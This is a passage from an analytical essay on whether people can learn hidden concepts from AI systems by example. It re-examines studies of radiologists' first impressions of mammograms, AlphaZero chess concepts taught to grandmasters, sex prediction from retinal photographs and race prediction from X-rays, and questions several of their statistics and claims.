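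d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a rate into a standard score. A d′ of 0 means guessing. For somebody who favours neither answer, a d′ of 1 corresponds to 69% correct on a set that is half abnormal.

| What radiologists saw | d′ | Equivalent accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms, as long as they liked | 1.9 | 83% |
| Mammograms, half a second | 1.14 | 72% |
| Mammograms, a quarter of a second | 1.0 | 69% |
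| The opposite breast, which had no visible lesion | 0.59 | 62% |
| Mammograms taken before any cancer was visible | 0.21 | 54% |

The last two rows are remarkable because those images contain nothing the radiologists could point to. In some studies, the women developed cancer two to three years after the mammogram. Several studies found no correlation between the radiologists' ratings and breast density, which would have been an obvious explanation that could be named. However, an accuracy of 54% is very close to guessing, and no clinic could act on it alone.

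Raat and colleagues tried to teach this impression to people without medical training. Fifteen volunteers completed nine sessions of 720 mammograms each. After rating each image, they learned whether it was normal or abnormal, but nobody told them what to look for. Before and after the training, and again a week or more later, they rated a separate set of 200 images, each shown for half a second.

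Average d′ rose only from 0.27 to 0.38, equivalent to going from about 55% to 57% correct. This could have been chance, and d′ fell back to 0.26 by the final test. Raat and colleagues also separately analysed the nine people whose scores had tended to rise during training. This group's improvement on the test set was statistically reliable, but it had also largely disappeared by the final test. Right after training, the group reached a d′ of 0.57 on images without a visible lesion, close to what radiologists had achieved in other experiments with images of the opposite breast.

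Picking out the people who improved after the fact can make chance look like improvement. Raat and colleagues tested for this by simulating thousands of people who guessed at random and sorting them in the same way, and they found no gain. That rules out pure guessing as the explanation, though nine people are still weak evidence. They also ran the test images through a neural network built to detect breast cancer. On images without a visible lesion, the version that used no extra maps of suspicious areas had an AUC of 0.505. AUC is the chance that a program scores a random abnormal image above a random normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. People seem to have recognised something in these images that the network mostly missed.

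Novices learn much faster when there is a lesion to find. The science magazine Research Outreach describes a study in which the neuroscientist Jay Hegdé trained volunteers to tell mammograms with visible signs of cancer from ones that had looked suspicious but proved benign. They too were told only whether each answer was right. All of them improved. According to Raat and colleagues, they reached a d′ of about 2.5, or 89% correct, after some 600 images on average. At first they mistook prominent parts of the breast for cancer, much as untrained people assume a prominent bead means a male chick. In further experiments, Hegdé's team also outlined the suspicious region after each answer, and performance improved. Hegdé stresses that these are among the easiest cancers to recognise, and that his volunteers are nowhere near being radiologists.

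### When examples teach

Taken together, the discs and the mammograms suggest four conditions for learning a concept from examples:

- **The learner can perceive the difference.** Both properties of a striped disc are plain to see, even if combining them is hard. With mammograms that contain no lesion, the signal is so faint that even radiologists get little from it. Sensitivity also varies from person to person: Raat's nine improvers could already sort such images slightly better than chance before any training.
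- **Correction follows each guess at once.** Ordinary work rarely provides this. A radiologist learns the truth about an early mammogram years later, if ever, whereas Raat's volunteers learned it immediately because the images came from an archive with known outcomes. An overseer's training set needs the same kind of archive.
- **There are enough trials, and they continue.** Six hundred were enough for the discs and for most of Hegdé's volunteers, while nearly 6,500 produced only a fragile skill with subtler images. Among radiologists, the accuracy of first impressions goes with the number of cases read per year and not with years of experience, so an overseer may need regular practice to keep the skill.
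- **The test separates rival rules.** With discs, the experimenter knows the boundary and can place the pairs. With a concept from a neural network, nobody may know which simpler rules come close to it. The tester can ask learners what they think they are looking for, then search for cases where that rule and the network's own label disagree.

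## AlphaZero's chess concepts, taught to grandmasters through puzzles

With the discs and the mammograms, somebody knew the right answers before the training began. Researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford tested whether examples can also teach concepts that people lack. They used AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and plays better than any human. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes how they extracted concepts from the program and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players with puzzles. Their 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, reported the same experiment.

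### A direction in the network

AlphaZero chooses its moves in two stages. A neural network estimates which moves in a position are promising and which side is winning. A search then plays out possible continuations, using these estimates to decide which to follow further. The search ends with one preferred line of play and many lines it rated lower.

For each position, every layer of the network produces a list of numbers, z, its internal state. Schut and colleagues represent a concept as another list, v, of the same length. To measure how strongly the concept is present, they multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results, which gives the dot product v·z. This assumes that each concept corresponds to a single direction in the space of internal states.

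They find these directions without any human labels, by comparing AlphaZero's preferred line with one it rejected. Call the internal states after t moves z⁺ₜ for the better line and z⁻ₜ for the worse one. They then look for the v that makes

|v₁| + |v₂| + |v₃| + … as small as possible, while v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every t

The concept is then something the better line has more of at every step. If the point of a plan is to avoid something, they reverse the inequality. Keeping the sum small pushes most entries of v to zero, which suits their definition of a concept as a minimal unit of useful knowledge. Problems of this form are called convex, and computers can solve them reliably because a solution that no small change can improve is also the best overall.

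Suppose a state had only three entries. After one move, the better line gives (2, 5, 1) and the worse line gives (1, 3, 4). After two moves, the lines give (1, 6, 5) and (3, 4, 2). Only the second entry is higher in the better line both times, so v = (0, 1, 0) meets both conditions. A list of zeros meets them too, so a usable version must require some gap between the lines. The layers that Schut and colleagues searched have 16,384 entries each, and a single pair of lines would leave far too many possible choices of v, so they added more rejected lines that branch off at later moves.

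Schut and colleagues took starting positions from AlphaZero's own games and kept those where two versions of the program, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. With that gap, the stronger version would score about 61% against the weaker one, so the disagreements should point to ideas that AlphaZero learned late.

The result, v, is a list of numbers with no name. To give people something to study, the researchers search for other positions in which v separates AlphaZero's preferred line from a worse one. They call these positions prototypes and use each as a chess puzzle, with AlphaZero's move as the solution.

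### What the filters let through

Many of the directions found this way are not useful for teaching. Some fit only one position, and others represent ideas that players already know. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) had found that many human concepts can be detected in the network, although it was trained without human games. Schut and colleagues therefore applied two filters.

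The first filter checks whether another AI system can learn the concept. The student is the most recent earlier version of AlphaZero that picks the same move as the finished program on fewer than 20% of the test prototypes. The researchers train it to imitate the finished program on some of the prototypes, then test it on the rest. For comparison, they train another copy on random positions from AlphaZero's games. In the published examples, students learned much faster from prototypes than from random positions. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, they reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of ordinary self-play.

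Students who trained on prototypes also improved more on random positions. The prototypes must therefore have taught some general chess skill, so a student's higher score does not prove that it learned one particular concept. The same doubt applies to the human players.

The second filter is for novelty. Schut and colleagues ran positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's games through the network and worked out a set of basic directions for each collection. They then tried to rebuild the concept's v by mixing k directions from one set or the other:

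novelty = error using the human games' directions − error using AlphaZero's directions

A concept passed only if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error for every k the researchers tried. They had already found that AlphaZero's games span slightly more independent directions than human games do in the two layers they searched, with 8,269 against 7,857 in one and 6,771 against 6,544 in the other.

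These figures compare games, which are an imperfect guide to what people know. A grandmaster may understand an idea that rarely comes up in recorded games, and AlphaZero's games may contain unusual positions for reasons unrelated to superior knowledge. "Novel" here means poorly represented in human play, as measured using AlphaZero's own network.

The first filter removed 97.6% of the candidates and the second removed 27.1% of those left, so 17 or 18 out of every 1,000 candidates passed both.

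### Four players and 103 answers

According to the chess blog post *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, the four players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Schut and colleagues do not link names to scores. Each player worked on three or four concepts that none of the others saw, in three phases:

1. The player solved four puzzles for each concept, without help.
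2. The player saw the same puzzles again, now with the lines that AlphaZero had calculated.
3. The player solved four new puzzles for each concept.

Puzzles were randomly assigned to the first and last phases, and the players weren't told which concept a puzzle belonged to. They summarised their thinking in their own words, but their scores depended on whether they found AlphaZero's solution. They had a fixed amount of time, and Schut and colleagues think it plausible that unlimited time would have led to deeper insights.

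| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Percentages in the preprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 0% to 42% |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 33% to 58% |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 25% to 42% |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 38% to 44% |

The counts first appeared in the published version. For the fourth player, the preprint's 44% fits 7 of 16 puzzles, but the published table has 7 of 15, which is 47%. The same table still lists this player's gain as 6%, which is right only for 16 puzzles. The error is minor, but it shows that a difference of one puzzle can change a score by three percentage points.

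Together the players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before seeing AlphaZero's lines and 24 of 51 afterwards, a rise from 25% to 47%. If the answers were independent, the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 40 percentage points. But each player gave a dozen or more answers and the puzzles come in groups of four, so the answers aren't fully independent and the real uncertainty is probably larger.

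The first player accounts for five of the eleven extra solutions. The other three players went from solving 13 of 40 puzzles to 19 of 39, and luck alone would produce a difference at least that large, in either direction, about one time in seven. All four players improved, which is some evidence of a real effect. If the teaching did nothing, each player would be no more likely to improve than to get worse, so all four would improve at most about one time in 16.

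Schut and colleagues also counted results by concept. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. Standard error is the usual measure of how far an average may be off by chance. That would put the gain seven standard errors above zero, which would be overwhelming evidence that the gain was not due to chance.

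The figure of 0.12 looks too small, however. The changes must be whole numbers that add up to 11, with eight rises, three zeros and two falls. The least scattered set that fits has five rises of two puzzles, three rises of one and two falls of one:

smallest possible standard error = √[(25 − 11²/13) / 12] / √13 ≈ 0.32

Here 25 is the sum of the squared changes. Unless Schut and colleagues calculated their figure in a less usual way, the gain is at most about 2.7 standard errors above zero. This could still be statistically significant, but it is much weaker evidence than the article suggests.

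The published abstract is also more modest than the preprint's. Schut and colleagues originally called the work "an important first milestone in advancing the frontier of human knowledge", but in the published version they describe a "preliminary human study" and a proof of concept.

### A bishop that goes the long way round

One grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for a certain concept in the first phase and two of four in the last. In one early puzzle, a white bishop is not yet in play, and the grandmaster moved it straight to a good central square, following the ordinary principle of getting pieces out and controlling the centre.

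AlphaZero instead puts the bishop on a square where it annoys Black, who pushes a pawn to drive it away. The bishop then retreats to the square the grandmaster chose. It is again Black's turn, and the position is the same as it would have been after the grandmaster's move, except that the pawn is one square further forward. That pawn had been helping to shelter Black's king.

The difference matters four moves later, when White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop. Players normally value a queen at nine points and those two pieces at six, so this looks like a bad trade. White comes out ahead if the pawn is on its new square, but the same sacrifice loses if the pawn is still on its old one.

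A second puzzle for the same concept looks different. AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move that guards two squares. In one continuation, this prepares White to sacrifice a pawn in front of its own king. The sacrifice opens the position when Black is badly placed to respond, though it seems reckless.

Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactics to exploit an opponent's weaknesses for long-term and preventive ends, often by improving the placement of one's pieces. That description would fit a lot of good chess. They concede that it is perhaps not clear exactly what the two examples have in common. They also mapped the concept's relationship to ones people have already labelled, and found links to gaining space and recapturing pieces. These links hint at what the concept means, but they would not let anybody sort positions by whether they show the concept.

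The rise from none to two out of four is also weaker evidence of learning than it sounds. If a player could solve two of the eight puzzles from the start, and the puzzles were split randomly between the first and last phases, four in each, both solvable puzzles would fall in the last phase 21% of the time.

Another prototype in the article shows that AlphaZero's plans can look unattractive. White's queen and rooks are ready to attack a weakened king, and most players would continue with a capture. AlphaZero instead moves the queen back to regroup on the other side of the board. The plan is slow and gives Black time to reorganise, but it is the only one that keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues roughly label the concept as manoeuvres that span the board, but warn that any such label oversimplifies it.

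In their main text, Schut and colleagues do not report a score for that concept or identify the five concepts that showed no improvement. With only four puzzles before and four after, a lower score does not necessarily mean that people cannot learn a concept. As the researchers note, the later puzzles may have been harder, or the player may have overthought them.

### Words for every move

The grandmasters had plenty to say about the moves, so the study doesn't show that they learned to recognise concepts nobody can name. One explained that the quiet queen move was useful because it kept an enemy knight out and protected a pawn, then picked out the pawn sacrifice as the part that was "not natural". Chick sexers often can't give a comparable explanation when they look at a difficult bird.

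The solutions were also a kind of explanation, and provided far more than a bare label such as "male" or "category A" does. A line of moves shows what a plan is for, and a grandmaster can test it by working out what happens if Black replies differently.

The players had no statement of what the puzzles for one concept had in common, and the researchers had no precise one. So the players could put each move into words, but the property that connected the moves remained unnamed. The researchers did not test whether the players recognised this property. They measured success by whether players found AlphaZero's move, and did not ask them to sort positions by whether they contained the concept or to say which puzzles belonged together.

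A recognition test would be easy to set up, since AlphaZero's network can label which positions are examples of a concept. The other positions in the test would have to be equally difficult but require a different idea.

The study measured whether players could anticipate AlphaZero's moves. That ability would be of some use to an overseer, even one who couldn't name the concept behind a move. But after the lessons, the players still got more than half of the puzzles wrong.

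### Learning to distrust the obvious move

*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* offers a different explanation for the low scores in the first phase. Strong players often know an idea and see it in the position, but reject it because they miss one critical move further on. The bishop puzzle fits this explanation well. Luring a pawn forward is a familiar idea, and it is decisive here because the queen sacrifice works several moves later. AlphaZero may simply have calculated further than the grandmaster.

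By itself, this explains only why the players' scores were low at first. Looking at the solutions to 12 or 16 puzzles presumably didn't make them much better at calculating, so something else must explain the rise in their scores, if it was real.

Schut and colleagues themselves suggest one explanation, that seeing a dozen strange solutions may have primed the players to look for strange moves in general. They think this is less likely with players this strong, who routinely search for hidden ideas, but they do not rule it out. Priming could also work together with calculation, since a player who has learned to take odd moves seriously will spend time calculating them and will sometimes find that they work.

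The test would not have revealed that a player had learned only to distrust the obvious move. The puzzles came from positions that even two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about, and in the published examples the obvious move is wrong. Such a player could therefore score better on puzzles of this kind, although the same habit would make them lose games when the obvious move is best.

A control group could separate these explanations. Schut and colleagues had one for their AI students, some of which trained on random positions, but not for the human players. It would have been inexpensive to use the four players as controls for one another. Each studied different concepts, so each could also have tried new puzzles for a concept that only another player had studied. If scores rose just as much on those puzzles, the players would have learned a general habit. If scores rose mainly on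 the concepts a player had studied, there would be much stronger evidence that the player had learned something specific.

### Which concepts reached the players

The players improved on eight of 13 concepts, or 62%. These 13 came from the small fraction of candidates that had passed both filters, and the first filter was meant to find concepts that a student could learn. The 62% is therefore not an estimate of the share of AlphaZero's concepts that people can learn.

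Some of the rejected 97.6% of concepts may still have been teachable. Schut and colleagues attribute that figure to their search for a student, an earlier version of AlphaZero, that chose AlphaZero's move less than 20% of the time. Many candidates may therefore have been rejected because earlier versions already played the right moves. The study gives no evidence of whether a person could learn many or few of AlphaZero's concepts.

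The filter is also an uncertain guide to what people can learn. The student, an earlier version of AlphaZero, has the same kind of network as its teacher and has learned from the same kind of games, so it may easily pick up a distinction that means nothing to a person. A person may also understand an idea that the student fails to learn from a few prototypes.

The search could also find only concepts that correspond to a single direction, and it looked for one concept behind each plan, although a plan may combine several. The players were exceptional, ranking in the top 0.004% of rated players worldwide. Schut and colleagues chose them because they expected that only people at the edge of human knowledge could learn something beyond it. Most overseers will be less expert in their fields than these players are in chess, and Schut and colleagues say that other learners may need a different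 kind of teaching.

Filtering for teachable concepts makes sense when the goal is to improve at chess, because it saves the grandmasters' time. But an overseer also has to care about concepts that are hard to teach, since they may influence the system's decisions just as much. If a developer showed overseers only the concepts that had passed such a filter, the overseers' good scores would not show whether they could recognise the rest.

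### A successor without human learners

Nobody appears to have repeated the grandmaster study with other players, though Schut and colleagues say a larger one is needed. In 2025, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, applied a version of the method to another chess network, which plays at grandmaster level without search. They studied how the network represents six concepts that players already have names for, such as control of the centre, and did not try to teach people anything from it.

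They could detect the human concepts with up to about 85% accuracy in the network's early layers, but typically with only 50% to 65% accuracy in a late layer. They take this as a sign that the network's processing becomes more alien as it gets closer to choosing a move. That would fit with Schut and colleagues' decision to look for new concepts in AlphaZero's final layers. But a late layer may have dropped information that no longer matters for the choice of move, so the difficulty of detecting a human concept there does not show that a superhuman one has replaced it.

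Lomasov and colleagues also tried Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting places of the pieces behind the pawns, making memorised openings useless. Detectors trained on ordinary chess were 4 to 11 percentage points less accurate there when they used the sparse directions. Accuracy for knight outposts (secure advanced squares for a knight) fell from 84% to 72%. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns, but the detectors may also have learned features that happened to accompany the concept in ordinary positions. The same could be true of a direction found in AlphaZero's games, and puzzles drawn only from similar games would not reveal it.

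## A patient's sex in retinal photographs, which doctors could not see until it was described

A photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, shows a bright disc where the optic nerve leaves the eye, blood vessels spreading out from the disc, and the fovea, a small pit that gives us our sharpest vision. Eye doctors study these photographs for signs of disease, but they knew of no visible difference between men's and women's retinas. They were surprised when Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained a neural network to tell the two apart. The network learned from photographs of 284,335 patients and reached an AUC of 0.97 on each of two other groups of patients. This means that, given one man's photograph and one woman's, it would pick out the man's 97% of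 the time.

Sex is a familiar concept with a name, but nobody could name or recognise the visible pattern behind the network's answers. Records give the patient's sex for each photograph, so researchers can check both the network and anyone who learns from it, which was harder with the chess puzzles.

In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) trained a network with a commercial tool that requires no programming, and it reached an AUC of 0.93. The network correctly classified 86.5% of new photographs from the same British research collection as its training data. On 252 photographs from a London eye hospital, accuracy fell to 78.6%. Damage around the fovea seems to explain most of the drop, since the network correctly classified 69.4% of eyes with the damage and 85.4% of eyes without it.

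*Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues, 2020) reports that doctors guessed at explanations ranging from the thickness of the optic nerve head to traces of mascara. Poplin's team had mapped the regions that influenced the answer. For sex, the maps mainly highlighted the optic disc, but they didn't show doctors what to look for there. The maps also came from smaller, weaker networks that the team had trained just for this purpose. Ilanchezian (2021) still found no conclusive evidence about which features mattered.

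### Fourteen hypotheses from a network

In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues set out to find the features and teach them to doctors. They first trained their own network on 3,306 photographs, all of healthy eyes so that it could not rely on diseases that are more common in one sex. It reached an AUC of 0.658 on one test set and 0.728 on another, far below the 0.97 of Poplin's network, probably because Poplin's had about 540 times as many photographs to learn from. A second network, trained with the sex labels shuffled, did no better than guessing.

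Next the researchers looked for clues in two kinds of picture. The first showed which regions influenced the network's answer, mainly the optic disc and the vessels. The second exaggerated the features the network responded to, by altering a photograph until the network classified it more strongly as male or female. The more "male" versions gained thick, tube-like structures resembling blood vessels, and their optic discs had sharper edges. From these impressions the researchers wrote 14 hypotheses they could check by measurement, such as "the area around the optic disc is darker in males".

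They then measured 100 new photographs and reported that nine of the 14 differences were statistically significant. Their results show ten with p-values below the usual threshold of 0.05, but they left out one of these, the vessel coverage of the macula (the area around the fovea), from the last phase. In that phase they measured 400 more photographs and confirmed five differences.

| In male eyes | Effect size, 100 photographs | Effect size, 400 photographs | Pairs judged correctly from this alone |
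|---|---|---|---|
| The traced vessels have more nodes, where branches meet | 0.98 | 0.30 | 58% |
| The vessels have more branches | 1.07 | 0.27 | 58% |
| The ring around the optic disc is darker | 0.35 | 0.24 | 57% |
| The vessels are longer in total | 0.79 | 0.21 | 56% |
| Vessels cover more of the upper quarter nearest the temple | 0.61 | 0.19 | 55% |

The effect size is the difference between the male and female averages, divided by the typical spread within each sex. The last column converts the results from the 400 photographs into how often somebody would pick the man's eye from a pair, one man's and one woman's, if they could measure that one feature exactly and nothing else.

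All five effects shrank on the larger set, some to a quarter of their original size. This often happens when researchers select results from a small sample, because chance has inflated some of the differences they select. The second dataset was meant to catch this, and it eliminated four of the nine effects. The evidence for the remaining five varies in strength. The published p-values fit one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. This is defensible, since each hypothesis predicted a direction. But two-sided tests would have confirmed only the nodes, the branches and the dark ring, assuming equal numbers of men's and women's eyes.

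### Fifteen minutes of training

Delavari and colleagues then tested whether people could learn to use these differences. They recruited 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs. Each person saw 100 pairs of photographs, each with a male and a female eye side by side, and chose the male one without being told whether the choice was right.

The training took about 15 minutes. It started with a short presentation that described the differences in words and pictures. Everyone then judged 50 more pairs and saw the correct choice after each. Finally, they repeated the 100-pair test, again without feedback.

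The ophthalmologists improved from 51.6% to 65.9% and the non-experts from 52.0% to 66.2%. Before the training, neither group had differed reliably from chance. The effect sizes, 2.64 and 2.28, are very large by the standards of psychology, but they compare the average gain with the variation between people, so they reflect how consistently people improved. After the training, both groups still got about a third of their answers wrong.

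An overseer would also usually have to judge a single photograph, which is harder than choosing from a pair. Under the same assumptions as in the earlier table of mammogram results, 66% accuracy on pairs corresponds to about 61% on single photographs.

Years of looking at retinas gave the doctors no advantage before or after the training. Delavari and colleagues compare this with the chick-sexing experiment, where novices caught up with professionals once someone had pointed out the shape of the bead. They suggest that the feature is hard to find but easy to apply. However, both groups had scored higher during practice, when their answers were corrected (74% for the ophthalmologists and 80% for the non-experts). The practice pairs may have been easier, or people may have applied the rule less well once the corrections stopped.

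Since everybody received both the descriptions and the 50 corrected examples, the study cannot show how much each contributed. The size of the verified differences provides a hint. If the five were independent of one another, their effect sizes would combine as

√(0.30² + 0.27² + 0.24² + 0.21² + 0.19²) ≈ 0.55

which corresponds to choosing correctly in about 65% of pairs. They are surely not independent, because vessels with more branches also tend to have more nodes and a greater total length. A person who applied the five descriptions perfectly would therefore probably have scored somewhat less than 65%, yet real people averaged 66%. They may have picked up something from the corrected pairs that the presentation did not mention. The differences may also have been clearer in the test photographs than in the 400 that the researchers measured. Training one group on the presentation alone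 and another on the corrected pairs alone would help to settle it.

An earlier attempt to teach people had gone much worse. Dieck and colleagues covered small parts of each photograph one at a time to see when their network's answer changed, which led them to the vessels around the optic disc. They then looked through hundreds of photographs that the network had classified correctly with high scores, and chose the angle between two veins as the easiest difference for people to judge. In an online quiz, they explained the angle, gave people 50 practice photographs with immediate feedback, and tested them on 50 more. The roughly 200 people who completed the quiz averaged 54%, and the best reached around 70%, while the network got 82.9%.

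Both courses gave a description followed by 50 corrected examples, so this format does not guarantee success. Delavari's learners did better, by about 61% to 54%, even after allowing for the easier task of choosing from pairs. Their presentation covered several differences between the sexes, which may have helped, but the quiz was also taken by a different group of people under less controlled conditions.

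### The same score for different reasons

After training, people did about as well as Delavari's own convolutional neural network (CNN), whose AUCs of 0.658 and 0.728 are equivalent to choosing correctly in 66% and 73% of pairs. Delavari and colleagues consider this consistent with people having learned "all the knowledge leveraged from the CNN".

Equal scores are weak evidence for that, because people can score well with the wrong concept, as they can with the striped discs. The doctors may have learned a property that tends to accompany the one the network uses but plays no part in the network's decision. Suppose the network responded to the texture of the tissue around the optic disc, and this tissue was also darker in men. A doctor who looked for a dark ring would often agree with the network without having learned to recognise the texture.

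The design leaves this possibility open. The last two phases compared men's eyes with women's without going back to the network, so they established facts about eyes rather than about the network. Delavari and colleagues openly say that they used the network's pictures only as inspiration for where to look. This does not matter to a doctor who wants new signs of disease, because a sign is useful if it is associated with the disease. But an overseer wants to foresee where the network will go wrong, so it matters a great deal whether the network uses the sign.

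Measured features can identify sex fairly well even when no neural network is used to choose them. In *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, the study to which Dieck's letter of the same title replied, Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2020) photographed 76 men and 36 women and measured properties that ophthalmologists already knew, including colours around the optic disc, the shape of the disc and the angles of the vessels. A formula combining seven of the measurements reached an AUC of 0.779, which the paper reports as an accuracy of 77.9%. The distinction matters because answering "man" every time would have given an accuracy of about 68%.

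The two lines of research partly agree. Yamashita's team found more green and blue light around the optic disc in women, which fits the brighter ring that Delavari's team found by starting from a network. This agreement makes the ring a more credible sign of sex but does not show that a network relies on it.

| Judge | AUC, or the equivalent share of pairs |
|---|---|
| People trained by Delavari and colleagues | 0.66 |
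| Delavari and colleagues' network | 0.66 and 0.73 |
| Yamashita and colleagues' formula, young adults | 0.78 |
| Korot and colleagues' network | 0.93 |
| Poplin and colleagues' network | 0.97 |

The rows come from different groups of patients, so small differences between them mean little. The gap between 0.78 and 0.97 is too wide to dismiss for that reason, so the larger networks almost certainly use information missing from the list of named features.

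Other results suggest that some of this information may be hard for people to see at all. Korot and colleagues had removed 714 photographs because specialists could not see the vessels, the optic nerve or the macula well enough to grade them. When they ran these rejected photographs through the network, it still identified the patient's sex correctly 77% of the time. They suspect that it picks up slight variations in brightness that people probably cannot distinguish. Colour cannot be the whole explanation, because Dieck's network reached its 82.9% accuracy on photographs whose processing had evened out the colour differences between the sexes.

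### How to tell which concept people learned

The simplest check is to compare mistakes, as Biederman and Shiffrar did with their novices and professional chick sexers. It needs some care, because two judges who are often right will often agree even if they have nothing else in common. Take a person who is right about 61% of photographs and a network that is right about 83%. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on

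0.61 × 0.83 + 0.39 × 0.17 ≈ 0.57

or 57% of photographs. Only agreement above this level suggests that they share a feature. Researchers can also look at one sex at a time and ask whether the men's eyes that trained people mistake for women's are the ones to which the network gives its least male scores. Dieck and colleagues did make a related comparison. They found no significant correlation between people's confidence and the network's on correctly classified photographs. But with people averaging 54%, there was little skill to compare.

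A sharper test would pair each man's photograph with a woman's that matches it on every feature people were taught, such as the length of the vessels, the number of branches and the darkness of the rings. Somebody who relies on those features should do no better than chance on these pairs. If the network still picks the man's eye as often as before, it does not need those features. If it does worse but stays above chance, it probably relies partly on those features or on something that goes with them.

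To separate a feature's effect from those of the features that occur with it, researchers have to change that feature alone. They could darken only the ring in a woman's photograph and see whether the network's score moves towards male. Crude edits can produce photographs unlike any real eye, so if the score doesn't move, they would need to check the result with more realistic edits. Image generators may help. The one in *Exploring Healthy Retinal Aging with Deep Learning* can alter characteristics such as sex in a retinal scan while keeping the person's identity and the camera settings fixed.

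In most women, each cell switches off one of its two X chromosomes at random, and Dieck and colleagues wondered whether their network was detecting a resulting patchwork in the retina. People with Turner syndrome are a naturally occurring altered case, because they have only one X chromosome and so should lack the patchwork. If the network depended on it, it should have classified many of them as male. It classified 33 of 36 as female, and the researchers dropped the idea. The five verified differences still lack this kind of evidence, which tests what the network uses and not just how men and women differ.

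### Who cannot see it, and when

Measurements made since the training study have not closed the gap. In *Relationship between fundus sex index obtained using color fundus parameters*, Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2024) combined 42 measurements into a score from 0 (most masculine) to 1 (most feminine). Among 1,653 people over 40 on the Japanese island of Kumejima, men averaged 0.35 and women 0.64. Scores varied so much within each sex that a cutoff halfway between the averages would classify only about 74% of people correctly. The score's AUC was 0.804.

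It is unclear what the score measures beyond a person's sex. Within each sex, it was weakly related to eye length and unrelated to height. Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2026), in *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, found more feminine scores among women with high blood pressure or diabetes. But only 27 of the women had diabetes, and when the researchers analysed all the factors together, only sex was significantly related to the score. They concede that their measurements may not fully capture the differences between men's and women's retinas.

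The 2024 paper recommends calculating a similar index with a neural network. Comparing the two indices for the same eyes, within each sex, would show how closely the named features track the network's index. Even a high correlation would not show whether the network uses those features or others closely related to them.

*Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference* (Vancouver Coastal Health Research Institute, 2024) reports that Ipek Oruç, who led the training study, thinks the gap between 66% and 100% shows there are more differences to find. Poplin's result of 0.97 is evidence that such differences account for much of that gap. It is less certain that people could learn to see them, because Korot's network performed well on photographs that specialists had rejected.

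The claim that doctors cannot see a patient's sex in the retina was true of doctors who had not been taught what to look for, but a 15-minute lesson made it partly out of date. In *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025) still write that ophthalmologists cannot identify sex better than chance, and cite their own 2023 experiment as evidence. That experiment supports the claim only for the test before the lesson.

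Chick sexers could recognise males long before psychologists gave novices a one-minute description. With retinal photographs, the description came first. No one already had the skill, so it could not be learned by apprenticeship. People learned to recognise the difference only after researchers had described a network's pictures in words and checked those descriptions by measurement.

This makes the case weak evidence that examples can teach an overseer concepts that words cannot. Ophthalmologists already had plenty of photographs of patients whose sex they knew and had not noticed a difference, so more photographs sorted by Poplin's network would probably not have helped. They saw the difference only after somebody told them where to look and what to compare. If a developer reports that people cannot recognise a concept, an overseer should ask whether anyone first looked for a description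 to give them. The same question applies to the claim that radiologists cannot see a patient's race in an X-ray.

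## Self-reported race in X-rays, a pattern radiologists cannot see

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to predict from X-rays whether a patient had identified as Asian, Black or White. They spent most of the paper trying to find out what the networks were using, but did not succeed. They treat race as a social, political and legal category and not as a stand-in for genetic ancestry, which makes the result harder to explain than the retinal one, because nobody had a particular organ or tissue in mind that should reveal a patient's race.

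The networks reached AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99 across the different kinds of X-ray. When Gichoya and colleagues trained a network on chest X-rays from one collection and tested it on another, the AUC stayed between 0.91 and 0.98. A network that had only learned patterns specific to one hospital should have done much worse elsewhere. The AUC was 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms.

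### Nowhere to draw the circle

Gichoya and colleagues tested the obvious explanations by predicting race from the suspected causes alone. Body-mass index gave an AUC of 0.55, and the diseases recorded for each patient gave at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and body build together reached only 0.65. The networks did well on patients whose X-rays showed no disease, with AUCs of 0.91 to 0.95, and did about equally well for men and women and for patients of different ages.

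These tests are less conclusive than they look, because body-mass index is a single number and a disease label is a yes or a no, whereas an X-ray shows a patient's build and illnesses in far more detail. Build and disease could therefore reveal more about race in the image than they do in the hospital's records. The paper also gives too little attention to a network trained on data with equal rates of disease in each group, which reached only 0.75. Balancing the data may also have left fewer images to learn from, so the drop doesn't prove that disease explains how the networks detect race.

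The researchers then degraded the images. A low-pass filter keeps broad areas of light and dark and removes fine detail, and a high-pass filter does the opposite. Networks trained on high-pass images could still predict race when the anatomy had disappeared and the radiologists on the team could not tell that the picture was an X-ray. Networks also predicted race better than chance from images of four by four pixels.

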